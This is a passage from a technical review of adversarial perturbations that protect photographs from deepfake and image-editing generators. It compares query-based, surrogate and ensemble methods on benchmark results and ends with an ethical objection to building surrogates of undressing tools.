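For example, an intended step of $(0.03, 0.04)$ across two pixels has a length of 0.05. If the first pixel can move only 0.01 before reaching its limit, clipping reduces the step to $(0.01, 0.04)$, with a length of about 0.041. The slide then uses the missing 0.009. Since the first pixel cannot move further, almost all of this goes to the second, which moves 0.049 in total. Sliding requires no queries because it only involves arithmetic on the attacker's own image.

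### The target as its own guide

The third technique replaces the surrogate. The gradient of the nullifying loss, $2J^{\mathsf{T}}d$, is out of reach because multiplying by $J^{\mathsf{T}}$ requires the target's weights. Yeh and colleagues multiply the output difference $d$ by $J$ itself, which takes only one more query:

$$v = Jd \approx \|d\|\,\frac{T(x^* + \sigma \hat{d}) - T(x^*)}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

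The attacker adds a faint copy of the output error to the input picture, sends the result to the target and looks at how the output changes. She then uses $v$ as the prior in P-RGF, in place of the surrogate's gradient.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the target's Jacobian had rows $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0, 0.8)$, and the output difference was $(1, -0.5)$. The product is

$$Jd = (0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-0.5),\; 0 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-0.5)) = (0.85, -0.4)$$

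and the true gradient is $(1.8, -0.6)$. Their cosine similarity is about 0.99, compared with 0.83 for the surrogate's Jacobian. A step of length 0.1 against $Jd$ lowers the loss from 1.25 to 1.07, the same to two decimals as a step against the true gradient.

The two products agree when $J$ is close to its own transpose. A diagonal Jacobian equals its transpose, so the argument relies on each input pixel mainly affecting the output pixel in the same place. The products can differ when the generator moves content. Suppose it shifts a row of three pixels one place to the right, and the middle output pixel is too bright, so $d = (0, 1, 0)$. The error came from the first input pixel, which $J^{\mathsf{T}}d = (1, 0, 0)$ correctly identifies. Feeding the error back through the generator shifts it to the right again, giving $Jd = (0, 0, 1)$. The cosine between the two products is 0, and the attack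 darkens the third input pixel, which did not cause the error.

Colour can cause the same problem even when nothing in the image moves. Each pixel has three colour values, and in a generator that turns blue shirts red, the blue input may affect the red output without the red input affecting the blue output. The single-pixel test, in which the blond-hair generator responded only in a small area, supports the claim about position but does not show how the colours mix within that area.

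### The 2021 experiment

Yeh and colleagues trained three CycleGANs as targets. One turns black hair blond, one adds eyeglasses to a portrait, and one turns blue shirts red in full-body photographs. They attacked 100 photographs per model with a budget of 0.1 per pixel and at most 100,000 queries.

They scored each result by how much of the edit the attack had undone:

$$s = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\|T(x^*) - x_0\|^2}{\|T(x_0) - x_0\|^2}\right)$$

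A score of 0 means the output is as far from the original photograph as it would be without protection, and 100 means the generator returned the original exactly. They counted scores of 75 or more as success, a threshold based on 50 people's ratings of 100 samples. Because the score uses squared distances, a score of 75 means a quarter of the squared change remains, which is half of the typical change per pixel.

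The table compares LaS-GSA with plain RGF, surrogate-guided P-RGF, Bandits-TD and Square, an attack that tries random square-shaped changes. It lists each attack's success rate and average number of queries per photograph.

| Attack | Success: hair | Success: glasses | Success: shirts | Queries: hair | Queries: glasses | Queries: shirts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaS-GSA | 85% | 95% | 40% | 42,917 | 40,298 | 79,934 |
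| P-RGF with a surrogate | 69% | 78% | 23% | 51,330 | 81,580 | 80,463 |
| RGF | 71% | 88% | 23% | 53,237 | 58,049 | 85,969 |
| Square | 23% | 40% | 25% | 87,196 | 60,194 | 80,778 |
| Bandits-TD | 0% | 10% | 0% | – | 90,019 | – |

LaS-GSA had the highest success rate and the lowest average on every generator. The surrogate did not raise the success rate of RGF on any of them. With 100 photographs, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so the 2-point difference between RGF and P-RGF on hair means nothing. LaS-GSA's lead of 16 or 17 points over P-RGF is harder to put down to chance. (The accompanying text gives that lead as 2% to 17%, which doesn't match the table.)

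On the shirts, even the best attack was far from reliable protection. It failed on 60 of the 100 photographs, and in some of the results Yeh and colleagues show, part of the shirt stayed dark purple.

The query averages almost certainly count every failure as 100,000 queries, since Bandits-TD failed on 90 photographs with glasses and averaged 90,019 queries. Excluding the failures gives each attack's average on the photographs where it succeeded.

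| Attack | Hair: queries per success | Glasses: queries per success | Shirts: queries per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RGF | 34,100 | 52,300 | 39,000 |
| P-RGF with a surrogate | 29,500 | 76,400 | 15,100 |
| LaS-GSA | 32,800 | 37,200 | 49,800 |

These figures do not rank LaS-GSA fairly, because an attack that succeeds on more photographs also succeeds on harder ones, which raises its average. They allow a fairer comparison of RGF and P-RGF on the shirts, where both succeeded 23 times. If those were mostly the same photographs, the surrogate cut the queries by 61%, as much as in the best case for classifiers. On the glasses, it made the attack slower and less successful. The surrogate's results in this experiment were therefore mixed, but the published averages make it look less useful than it was.

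By the same arithmetic, Square needed only about 485 queries for each of its 40 successes on glasses. Some photographs are evidently very easy to protect, so an attacker could save queries by first trying a method that uses few of them.

### Which of the three techniques mattered

Yeh and colleagues also tested partial versions of the attack on the hair generator.

| Version | Success | Average queries |
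| --- | --- | --- |
| RGF | 71% | 53,237 |
| Sliding only | 76% | 48,849 |
| Self-guiding prior only | 81% | 49,743 |
| Prior and sliding | 84% | 43,694 |
| Prior and limit-aware sampling | 80% | 51,871 |
| All three (LaS-GSA) | 85% | 42,917 |

The self-guiding prior raised the success rate the most, by 10 points, and sliding saved the most queries. Limit-aware sampling had no clear effect. Adding it to the prior alone lowered the success rate by a point and used more queries, while adding it to the prior and sliding together raised the rate by a point. This is expected if the scale is fixed for each photograph and equal for most pixels.

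This table also gives a cleaner comparison of the two priors than LaS-GSA against P-RGF, because LaS-GSA also uses sliding and limit-aware sampling, which would work just as well with a surrogate. On the hair generator, RGF succeeded on 81% of photographs with the self-guiding prior and 69% with the surrogate's. The 12-point difference is about twice its standard error. There is no such comparison for glasses or shirts.

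### How far the result counts against surrogates

The surrogates had the same design as the targets, which gave them an advantage. But Yeh and colleagues trained each of the three on only 100 pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how P-RGF would do with a surrogate trained on thousands.

A bad surrogate doesn't fully explain the result on glasses, though. P-RGF ignores a prior that agrees poorly with the target's gradient, so a useless surrogate should add only the few queries needed to measure the agreement. Yet P-RGF used 41% more queries than RGF and succeeded on 10 fewer photographs. One possible reason is that its formula for the prior's weight accounts for only one step at a time, while a surrogate's errors tend to persist from one step to the next. Over hundreds of steps, a prior that is better than random directions at each step could still do worse overall.

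Yeh and colleagues could also have corrected the surrogate's gradient by passing the target's own output difference through the surrogate's Jacobian, an option they don't mention. It would have required no extra queries, since LaS-GSA also needs the target's output at every step.

The choice of generators helped the self-guiding prior. Changing the colour of hair or a shirt leaves everything in place, and $Jd$ and $J^{\mathsf{T}}d$ are most alike when nothing moves. Eyeglasses are a harder test because the generator has to draw a new object, and LaS-GSA's lead over plain RGF was smallest there, at 7 points. But RGF had reached 88% on eyeglasses, which left little room for a bigger lead.

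An undressing tool is further from these cases. DeepNude masked the clothes and painted a body over the gap. Most of the output difference lies inside the masked region, where the painting network ignores its input. Feeding the difference back into that region might barely change the output, so $Jd$ would contain little information. The pixels that do influence the painted body, such as the edges of the clothes and the position of the limbs, would show up in $J^{\mathsf{T}}d$ and in the gradient of a good surrogate. Nobody appears to have tested this. An attack could still work by spoiling the mask, because the masking network does depend on the clothes.

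Yeh and colleagues cite *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) to support the idea that input pixels mostly affect the same output pixels. That paper does explain that such generators preserve the shape and position of objects, but it mainly studies a less convenient property, their tendency to hide information. A CycleGAN has to rebuild the original picture from the translated one, so it learns to hide the missing details in the translation as a pattern too faint to see, which makes the generators very sensitive to faint noise. In a task that replaced one actor with another, a standard CycleGAN scored 6.5 on a measure of this sensitivity, while one trained with random noise added to its translations scored 1.1.

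This sensitivity probably helps any attacker, since small changes to the input have large effects. It may also be one reason surrogates of CycleGANs do badly. The hidden code depends on the training run, and a second CycleGAN trained on the same pictures need not learn the same one. The self-guiding prior avoids this problem because it queries the target itself. Training with noise, which Bashkirova and colleagues recommend for better translations, might make the generator harder to attack with or without a surrogate.

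The budget also matters. A limit of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, twice what Huang and colleagues allowed. In the white-box tests on GANimation, gradient steps mostly failed at 0.05 and mostly succeeded at 0.1. LaS-GSA might lose a good part of its success at 0.05, but its tests did not include any budget below 0.1.

The evidence favors surrogates more for distorting attacks. Huang and colleagues trained a perturbation generator on a surrogate, and without any queries it succeeded almost as often as the attack by Ruiz and colleagues on StarGAN, which used about 313 queries per picture. Both groups used celebrity portraits and a threshold of 0.05, though their limits on the perturbation differed. An attacker who only wants to spoil the picture may therefore need no queries if she has enough data for the surrogate. There is no comparable result for nullifying attacks with a well-trained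 surrogate.

### Why 393 and 42,917 are not rival figures

The experiments in the two query-only papers differ in almost every respect that affects the query count, so the earlier attack's hundredfold lower count is not good evidence that it was more efficient.

| | Ruiz and colleagues | Yeh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | GANimation and StarGAN | Three CycleGANs |
| Goal | Nullify GANimation, distort StarGAN | Nullify |
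| Success | Distance to the original at most 0.005 (GANimation), or distortion of 0.05 (StarGAN) | At least 75% of the squared change undone |
| Limit on the perturbation | Average total length of 3 to 6, no clipping of single values | 0.1 for each value |
| Most queries allowed | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Average queries for the best attack | 393 and 313 | 40,298 to 79,934 |

The success criterion probably matters most. A fixed distance of 0.005 is easy to reach if the generator changes little, and GANimation only adjusts an expression. In the white-box tests it was the most resistant generator because those tests required a large distortion. Here, half of the attacks on it succeeded within 20 queries. When Ruiz and colleagues relaxed the threshold to 0.01, LUP's average fell from 393 to 83.

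The later criterion is relative, so it is harder to meet when the edit is larger. On one portrait, LaS-GSA needed 1,056 queries to reach a score of 40, 6,331 to reach 54, 10,551 to reach 67, 31,651 to reach 75 and 100,000 to reach 94. The attack would have counted as a failure with a limit of 10,000 queries, but a threshold of 50 would have made it a success with a fifth of the queries needed to reach 75.

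We also can't tell from the two perturbation limits which experiment was harder. In a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, changing every value by 0.1 gives a perturbation with a total length of about 44, so LaS-GSA could make a much larger change overall, but SimBA could make a much larger change to any one value. Comparing the attacks would require running both on the same generator with the same limit and threshold. Yeh and colleagues did not run SimBA or LUP. The only attack they ran from the earlier paper was Bandits-TD, which did poorly in both papers.

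### Later work with queries

Few researchers have followed up on either attack. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense*, still cite these two groups when they describe defences that query an unknown generator. Most later black-box defences rely on transfer. *Restricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Against DeepFake Face Swapping* (2022) rejects query attacks as impractical for real-world defence. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (2026) defines the black-box setting as one in which the defender relies on transfer between models or on surrogates, which excludes queries.

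AEGIS, from *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), is an exception, designed for use with or without the target's weights. Li, Xue and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier defences to clipping, much as the 2021 work did, but they drop the per-pixel limit instead of moving along it. Their method passes the photograph through a diffusion model, a network that builds a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and adds a little of the perturbation at each step. The diffusion model then smooths the perturbation so that it looks natural. Without the weights, they estimate the gradient by NES. The black-box tests cover StarGAN, two other GANs that edit faces, a face-swapping model and a diffusion model that generates new pictures of a given person.

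The cost of AEGIS follows from its algorithm. With $n$ random directions, $T_2$ denoising steps and $K$ repetitions, it needs about

$$2\,n\,T_2\,K$$

queries per photograph. As an illustration, 20 directions, 10 steps and 10 repetitions would take 4,000. There is no surrogate to train, but the bill again comes due for every new picture.

The time and money these queries take depend on the service. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) considered query attacks on commercial editors that follow written instructions, such as GPT-Image and Gemini. These editors are not image-to-image GANs, but people can now easily use them to alter a photograph. One query takes 15 to 30 seconds, and the thousands of queries needed for one picture would cost over $50. At that speed, 393 queries take 1.6 to 3.3 hours, and the 42,917 queries that LaS-GSA averaged on the hair generator take 7 to 15 days.

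## Surrogates that do not copy the target's function

The surrogates described so far make the same kind of edit as the target. An attacker can also compute gradients on a model that does something else, provided it responds to small changes in a face much as the target does, because that similarity makes perturbations transfer. The attacker then doesn't need to query the target or train a copy of it. Researchers have tried this with networks that only reconstruct a face, groups of published generators, and face recognition networks. A network that only reconstructs faces can't be used to undress people in photos, which matters for the ethical argument in the next section.

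### A network that rebuilds faces

The attack in *Restricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Against DeepFake Face Swapping* uses an autoencoder as its surrogate. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, its features, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from them. The researchers trained theirs to minimise

$$\|S(x) - x\|_1 + \|S(\hat{x}) - \hat{x}\|_1$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the same portrait, slightly rotated, rescaled or shifted. The second term makes the surrogate less sensitive to small changes in the input, which they expected to help the attack transfer. Training requires only portraits, with no outputs from the target and no examples of the edit.

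Their main target was the original DeepFake program, which swaps the faces of two people. It has one encoder for both people and a separate decoder for each. Each decoder learns to rebuild its own person's face. To swap faces, the program passes one person's encoded features to the other person's decoder. The target's encoder therefore does the same job as the surrogate's, and the attack should transfer if the two encoders represent faces in similar ways.

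The researchers then trained a perturbation generator $P$, as Huang and colleagues did. Writing $E$ for the surrogate's encoder, the part of the objective that does the damage is

$$e^{-\|E(x) - E(x + P(x))\|_1} + e^{-\|S(x) - S(x + P(x))\|_1}$$

Each term equals 1 when the perturbation changes nothing. The first falls towards 0 as the features move away from their normal values, and the second falls towards 0 as the rebuilt picture moves away from its normal version. Another network learns to remove the perturbation, and training with two discriminators encourages the altered portraits to look like real ones.

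This surrogate is only useful for distorting attacks. A good reconstruction model already returns the original photograph, so the nullifying loss on it starts close to zero and provides no useful gradient.

The last stage deliberately makes the perturbation fit the surrogate less closely. It starts from a random point near the first perturbation and takes ten gradient steps that shift the features in the same direction as before, within a budget of 0.03 (about 8 of the 255 brightness steps). The researchers expected a perturbation that is suboptimal on the surrogate to work better on other models, because it depends less on the surrogate's quirks.

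They tested the attack on face-swapping models they had trained on 6,274 pictures of 78 people, none of which the surrogate had seen. They measured the structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures, between the swapped faces with and without protection. Under the same conditions, six existing attacks lowered SSIM to between 0.750 and 0.811, and theirs lowered it to 0.731. Leaving out the removal network, the feature term or the last stage raised it to between 0.752 and 0.761.

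The altered portraits had an SSIM of 0.951 with the originals, so the swaps changed considerably more than the inputs did. The comparison doesn't include random noise of the same size, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from the surrogate's gradient and how much any disturbance of that size would have caused.

The researchers also tested the perturbations on four portrait-editing generators. The SSIM was 0.591 for StarGAN, 0.796 for GANimation, 0.841 for AttGAN and 0.864 for SaGAN. Only StarGAN's output was badly distorted, and StarGAN is easy to attack. In the white-box tests of Ruiz and colleagues, a single gradient step succeeded on every picture. The attack also made fakes slightly easier to detect, as five detectors classified the distorted face swaps 1.4 to 4.9 percentage points more accurately than the ordinary ones.

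### An ensemble of public generators

An attacker who doesn't know which generator she faces can compute one perturbation against an ensemble of several published models, as Liu and colleagues did with classifiers.

For face editors, a well-known version from 2022 is CMUA (cross-model universal adversarial watermark). It produces a single pattern that distorts the outputs of several generators and that the defender adds to every photograph. According to *Adaptive Equilibrium* (Zheng, Wang and Guo, 2026), computing the pattern takes more than five hours on one graphics card. After that, protecting each additional photograph takes almost no computation.

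Shim and Yoon (2023), in *LEAT*, attack the generators' encoders and ignore their outputs. Many generators encode the face first and apply the requested edit afterwards. A defender can't know whether somebody will ask for blond hair or an older face, and with a generator that follows typed instructions she couldn't list all the possible edits. The encoder does the same thing whatever the request, so the attack looks for

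$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{k} L\big(E_k(x_0),\, E_k(x_0 + \delta)\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $E_k$ is the encoder of the $k$-th generator and $L$ is a distance. Shim and Yoon used four generators: StyleCLIP and DiffAE, which edit portraits, SimSwap, which swaps faces, and ICface, which transfers expressions. With edits that neither attack had seen, theirs succeeded 87.50% of the time on average, compared with 84.65% for an attack on the outputs. It was also about 46 times faster, because it never has to run the rest of the generator.

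Combining the gradients takes some care, because they can differ greatly in length. Suppose two generators give the gradients $(10, -10)$ and $(-0.1, 0.3)$ for two pixels. Their sum is $(9.9, -9.7)$, so the attack brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, exactly as the first generator's gradient indicates. The other generator has no influence. Shim and Yoon scale each gradient to length 1 before adding:

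$$(0.71, -0.71) + (-0.32, 0.95) = (0.39, 0.24)$$

With scaling, the attack brightens both pixels. This is the right change for the first generator on one pixel and for the second generator on the other. Scaling raised the average success rate on the four generators in the ensemble from 24.70% to 85.85%. Without scaling, the attack disrupted only DiffAE.

The perturbation transfers only if the hidden target's encoder resembles those in the ensemble. Shim and Yoon tested transfer to StarGAN, which was not in the ensemble, with 500 portraits and a budget of 0.05. The table compares their attack with random noise at the same scale. It gives the mean squared error (MSE) between the outputs with and without protection, the change in identity according to a face-recognition network, and LPIPS, a distance based on a trained network that is meant to match human judgement. The last column contains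 their thresholds for success.

| Measure | Random noise | Ensemble attack on outputs | Ensemble attack on encoders | Threshold for success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared error | 0.0213 | 0.0365 | 0.0409 | 0.05 |
| Identity change | 0.1565 | 0.2887 | 0.3482 | 0.6 |
| LPIPS | 0.2214 | 0.3458 | 0.3795 | 0.4 |

The encoder attack's averages stay below all three thresholds, and random noise does about half as much damage. Some individual portraits may have exceeded the thresholds, but these results are weak evidence for a claim of strong transfer.

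### Features that identify a person

A face-recognition network turns a portrait into a vector, and two portraits of the same person give vectors that point in nearly the same direction. The distance between two identities is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. Many face-swapping generators use such a vector to take the identity from one photograph, and they take the pose, expression and lighting from another. SimSwap, for example, compresses the identity photograph into a vector of 512 numbers.

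NullSwap attacks this step without using any face-swapping generator. Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026), who compared it with other defences, describe it as a network $r$ that redraws the photograph and learns by minimising

$$\lambda_{\text{recon}}\, L_{\text{recon}}(r(x), x) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{ID}}\, L_{\text{ID}}(r(x), x)$$

The first term penalises visible changes, and the second rewards a large identity distance between the redrawn photograph and the original. NullSwap adjusts the weights during training and steers the identity towards a null value that belongs to nobody. A face swapper that receives the redrawn photograph then inserts the wrong face.

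SCOL (style code orchestration in latent space), by the same researchers, has the same objective but inverts the identity by manipulating a generator's internal codes, without an outside recognition network. Its perturbations presumably transfer only if the target encodes identity in a similar way.

NullSwap depends on the target extracting identity with something like a face-recognition network. When someone swaps a woman's face into a pornographic video, her photograph is the identity source, so NullSwap addresses that threat directly. A generator that recolours hair or paints a body over clothes doesn't need to extract identity. Its output may carry over identity features from the photograph, but there is no reason to expect the edit to fail when those features are disturbed.

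### Transfer in a benchmark of eight generators

The papers that introduced these methods use different generators and measures, so their published results are hard to compare. Baek and colleagues tested seven defences on the same portraits and the same eight generators. StarGAN, StyleCLIP and DiffAE edit portraits, while SimSwap, pSp-mix, BlendFace, DiffSwap and DiffFace swap faces. DiffAE, DiffSwap and DiffFace are diffusion models.

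Five of the defences need the weights of one generator:

- PGD is projected gradient descent with a distorting loss.
- Disrupting is the method of Ruiz and colleagues, with blur included in the optimisation.
- DF-RAP includes a simulation of JPEG compression.
- Anti-Forgery changes only the colours of the photograph and leaves its brightness alone.
- Latent Attack disturbs the features inside the generator's encoder.

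The other two, SCOL and NullSwap, need no access to the target. To measure transfer for the first five, Baek and colleagues divide the damage done by a transferred perturbation by the damage done by one made for the target:

$$\text{TE} = \frac{L\big(T(x_0),\, T(x^*_S)\big)}{L\big(T(x_0),\, T(x^*_T)\big)}$$

Here $x^*_S$ is the photograph altered with the surrogate's weights, and $x^*_T$ is the one altered with the target's. The ratio, called transfer efficiency, cannot exceed 1 and is averaged over targets and measures of damage.

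With StarGAN as the surrogate, the averages were 0.43 for Latent Attack, 0.44 for PGD, 0.55 for Anti-Forgery, 0.58 for Disrupting and 0.59 for DF-RAP. On a second collection of portraits, they ranged from 0.29 to 0.46. There are three reasons to think that the share of its effect a perturbation really keeps on an unfamiliar generator is much lower than the roughly one half measured here.

First, some targets resist most perturbations. On DiffSwap, four of the five defences produced a mean squared error between 0.0043 and 0.0047, almost regardless of how they changed the photograph, even though each had the generator's weights. A transferred perturbation with no effect would therefore produce about the same error as one made for DiffSwap, giving a ratio close to 1.

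Second, one of the measures, BRISQUE, rates how unnatural a picture looks without comparing it to a reference picture, so even an undamaged picture scores above zero. On StarGAN, PGD's output scored 36.5. It still scored 17.4 after strong JPEG compression had almost wiped out the perturbation, which would count as 48% of the effect if the two scores were simply divided.

Third, the divisor, the damage an attack does with the target's weights, depends on the method. With StarGAN's weights, Disrupting and DF-RAP do less than a quarter of the damage PGD does, which makes their transferred results look better by comparison.

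The raw errors are more informative. Baek and colleagues used DiffAE and SimSwap as the ensemble for both CMUA and LEAT, and tested the perturbations on four other generators. The table gives the mean squared error between the outputs with and without protection.

| Target | Ensemble (same figure for CMUA and LEAT) | PGD made for the target | Latent Attack made for the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
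| StarGAN | 0.0562 | 1.3715 | 0.0958 |
| StyleCLIP | 0.0122 | 5.4086 | 0.2117 |
| pSp-mix | 0.0062 | 0.5427 | 0.0830 |
| BlendFace | 0.0002 | 0.0591 | 0.0040 |

The ensemble's effect is 4% of PGD's on StarGAN and about 1% or less on the other models. It is 59% of Latent Attack's on StarGAN and 5% to 8% on the others. The ensemble's effect exceeds 0.05, the usual threshold for a noticeable distortion, only on StarGAN.

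The published error values for CMUA and LEAT agree to four decimal places on all four generators, as do three of the four identity scores. The two methods attack different parts of the generators, so they should not produce identical results. Most likely, somebody copied one method's results into the other's table, so the true figures for one method are unknown. Shim and Yoon's error of 0.0409 on StarGAN, with a larger ensemble, suggests that the StarGAN figure is at least plausible for LEAT.

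The benchmark reports small differences between ensembles and single surrogates. CMUA raised the error by 0.0001 to 0.0085 over PGD on one generator. LEAT's error ranged from 0.0110 below Latent Attack's to 0.0036 above it. CMUA's largest identity gain was on StyleCLIP, where the score rose from about 0.03 to 0.08. Baek and colleagues conclude that ensembles generalise better but perform slightly worse on the generators they include. The drop on those generators was slight for LEAT, which lost 2% to 7% of its error, but CMUA lost 82% on DiffAE and 74% on SimSwap.

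### From StarGAN to its relatives

Zheng and colleagues tested this more directly by optimising on StarGAN alone and testing on three other portrait-editing GANs. They compared their own method, AEF, with four existing ones, using a perturbation budget of 0.05. Each method produced one universal perturbation for all photographs. The table shows how often the error within the edited area exceeded 0.05.

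| Method | StarGAN (surrogate) | AGGAN | HiSD | AttGAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMUA | 100% | 99.74% | 0.28% | 0.00% |
| FOUND | 100% | 99.67% | 1.32% | 0.02% |
| DWT | 100% | 98.97% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| TSDF | 100% | 99.85% | 0.58% | 0.00% |
| AEF | 100% | 99.99% | 2.91% | 0.08% |

The perturbations work almost perfectly on AGGAN and almost never on HiSD or AttGAN. All four generators edit faces and were trained on the same set of celebrity portraits, so sharing a task and a training set did not ensure that the perturbations would transfer.

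Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. StarGAN feeds the requested edit into the network with the photograph, so the request affects every layer. AttGAN adds the request to the features only after the encoder has processed the photograph. HiSD extracts a style from a reference picture and mixes it in deep in the generator. AGGAN adds a mask that confines the edit to part of the picture, but Zheng and colleagues consider the rest of its design very similar to StarGAN's.

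Adding more generators to the surrogate didn't solve the problem. Optimising on StarGAN, AGGAN and AttGAN together raised AEF's success on HiSD only from 2.91% to 3.63%, and lowered CMUA's from 0.28% to 0.08%. AttGAN was equally resistant when it was left out of the surrogate, with success rates of 0% to 4%. AEF is designed for ensembles and gives more weight to whichever generator is currently most resistant. This evens out its success across the generators in the ensemble, but provides no information about a generator outside it. When AEF had access to the parameters of all four generators, it succeeded at least 99.65% of the time on each.

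These results look much worse than those of Huang and colleagues, whose perturbation generator succeeded at least 90% of the time on four designs it had not been trained on. But the tests differ. Huang and colleagues tailored a perturbation to each portrait and trained their own surrogate alongside the perturbation generator, whereas a universal perturbation has to work without knowledge of the photograph. Zheng and colleagues also say that transfer to unseen architectures was not their main goal. Still, someone who uses a downloaded StarGAN as the surrogate should expect protection against models closely related to StarGAN and very little protection against others.

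### Diffusion generators

Many newer generators are diffusion models, which have a very different structure from an image-to-image GAN surrogate. Even an attacker who has a diffusion model's weights has trouble attacking it. Baek and colleagues ran PGD on DiffAE with different numbers of denoising steps.

| Denoising steps | Mean squared error | LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1200 | 0.4112 |
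| 20 | 0.0376 | 0.3988 |
| 50 | 0.0224 | 0.3228 |
| 100 | 0.0206 | 0.3024 |
| 200 | 0.0193 | 0.2791 |

The error falls by 84% between 10 and 200 steps, mostly between 10 and 20. They conclude that the repeated denoising gradually removes the perturbation. But they don't make clear whether they recomputed the perturbation for each number of steps. If they computed it with 10 steps and reused it, the longer versions were in effect different models, and some of the drop in error would come from the perturbation failing to transfer.

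Attacks on identity did better against these generators. To measure them, Baek and colleagues introduced the calibrated identity ratio:

$$\text{CIDR} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{ID}}(x_0,\, T(x_0))}{L_{\text{ID}}(x_0,\, T(x^*))}$$

The numerator is the identity distance between the original photograph and the generator's normal output. This distance is rarely zero because generators distort faces even without protection. The denominator is the distance when the photograph is protected. If protection doubles the distance from 0.2 to 0.4, the ratio is 0.5. A value of 0 means protection made no difference. In the table, PGD and Latent Attack have access to the target's weights and NullSwap does not.

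| Generator | PGD | Latent Attack | NullSwap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarGAN | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| StyleCLIP | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| SimSwap | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| pSp-mix | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| BlendFace | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| DiffAE (diffusion) | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| DiffSwap (diffusion) | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| DiffFace (diffusion) | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

NullSwap beats PGD on all three diffusion models without access to any of them. SCOL's ratios on the two diffusion face swappers, 0.11 and 0.41, are lower than NullSwap's but well above PGD's. Baek and colleagues explain that a diffusion model uses the source photograph throughout generation, so an error in how it processes that photograph affects every step and denoising does not remove it. Latent Attack's result on the two face swappers is consistent with this explanation, since the attack also disturbs the features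 that guide generation.

The ratio can be misleading for generators that edit a photograph, though, because NullSwap changes the photograph's identity features before any generator is involved. A generator that returned its input untouched would have an identity distance of 0 without protection, so the ratio would be a perfect 1 even though the attack had not disrupted the generator. The pixel errors suggest that something like this happens with StarGAN. NullSwap changes the photograph by a mean squared error of 0.0036, and StarGAN's output by only 0.0054. StarGAN evidently makes the requested edit as usual and passes on the altered identity features.

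SCOL's figures have a similar explanation. Its output error of 0.0590 on StarGAN is respectable for a method with no access to the generator, but it changed the input photograph by 0.0617. That is a typical change of about 30 of the 255 brightness steps, compared with about 5 for PGD and 8 for NullSwap. This is too large to count as imperceptible protection, so SCOL's results aren't comparable with those of the other methods.

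Face swappers are the right models for judging identity attacks, and NullSwap performs impressively on them for a method that needs neither queries nor the target's weights. But the ratio comes from a face-recognition network, and NullSwap was trained to fool such networks, so a woman's friends might still recognise her in a video that the network matches to nobody.

### JPEG compression and blur

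Websites usually recompress uploaded photographs, so a perturbation has to survive processing before it reaches any generator. Baek and colleagues tested this with a Gaussian blur and with JPEG compression at quality settings of 90 and 70, where 70 is the stronger compression. The table shows the mean squared error on StarGAN.

| Defence | No processing | JPEG, quality 90 | JPEG, quality 70 | Strong blur |
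| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 1.3715 | 0.1190 | 0.0021 | 0.0562 |
| Anti-Forgery | 1.6180 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0130 |
| Latent Attack | 0.0958 | 0.0157 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| Disrupting | 0.3003 | 0.0796 | 0.0596 | 0.3166 |
| DF-RAP | 0.2694 | 0.3342 | 0.1142 | 0.0185 |
| SCOL | 0.0590 | 0.0571 | 0.0575 | 0.0562 |

PGD and Anti-Forgery, the two strongest attacks on unprocessed photographs, are among the most easily weakened by processing. JPEG compression at quality 70 removes more than 99.8% of PGD's effect, and even mild compression ruins Anti-Forgery, probably because JPEG stores colour less precisely than brightness. Disrupting holds up best against blur and DF-RAP against JPEG, which are the kinds of processing their optimisation included. DF-RAP does poorly against blur, so preparing for one kind of processing doesn't necessarily help with another. SCOL loses almost none of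 its effect because its changes to the photograph are so large.

The benchmark also includes a milder blur, but that setting probably didn't alter the images at all. On StarGAN, PGD's error was 1.3715 both with and without the blur, and Anti-Forgery's was 1.6180 in both cases. A real blur would have changed such fine perturbations at least slightly.

Apart from SCOL, the defences in this table had StarGAN's own weights. A surrogate's perturbation would have to survive both the change of generator and the compression, starting from a much smaller effect. The face-reconstruction attack faced a mild version of this double test, since the researchers resized and randomly transformed the protected portraits before swapping the faces, but they report no results for compression. An attacker can prepare for it by simulating compression on the surrogate. If $C$ is a differentiable approximation of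 JPEG, she maximises

$$\|S(C(x_0 + \delta)) - S(x_0)\|^2$$

instead of the ordinary distorting loss. This needs no knowledge of the target, only a guess about how the website will treat the photograph. For DF-RAP, which does the same with the target's weights, the price was about 80% of PGD's error on unprocessed photographs.

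## The ethical objection to copying an unethical generator

Even if a surrogate of an undressing tool were cheap to train and its perturbations transferred well, it might still be wrong to build one. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection in one sentence of their 2021 work. After listing the data and computation that surrogates need, they add that making a model with functions similar to the target's is "morally questionable" when the target is an unethical image-to-image GAN. They give no reasons, but the argument they have in mind is probably this one:

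1. A surrogate is useful only if it does what the target does, so a useful surrogate of an undressing tool undresses people.
2. Making another working undressing tool is wrong, or at least dangerous. Somebody may steal it or misuse it, its training pictures show people who never agreed to this, and it produces fake nudes whenever it runs.
3. A defender can protect photographs in a less harmful way, by querying the target.
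4. Therefore nobody should build the surrogate.

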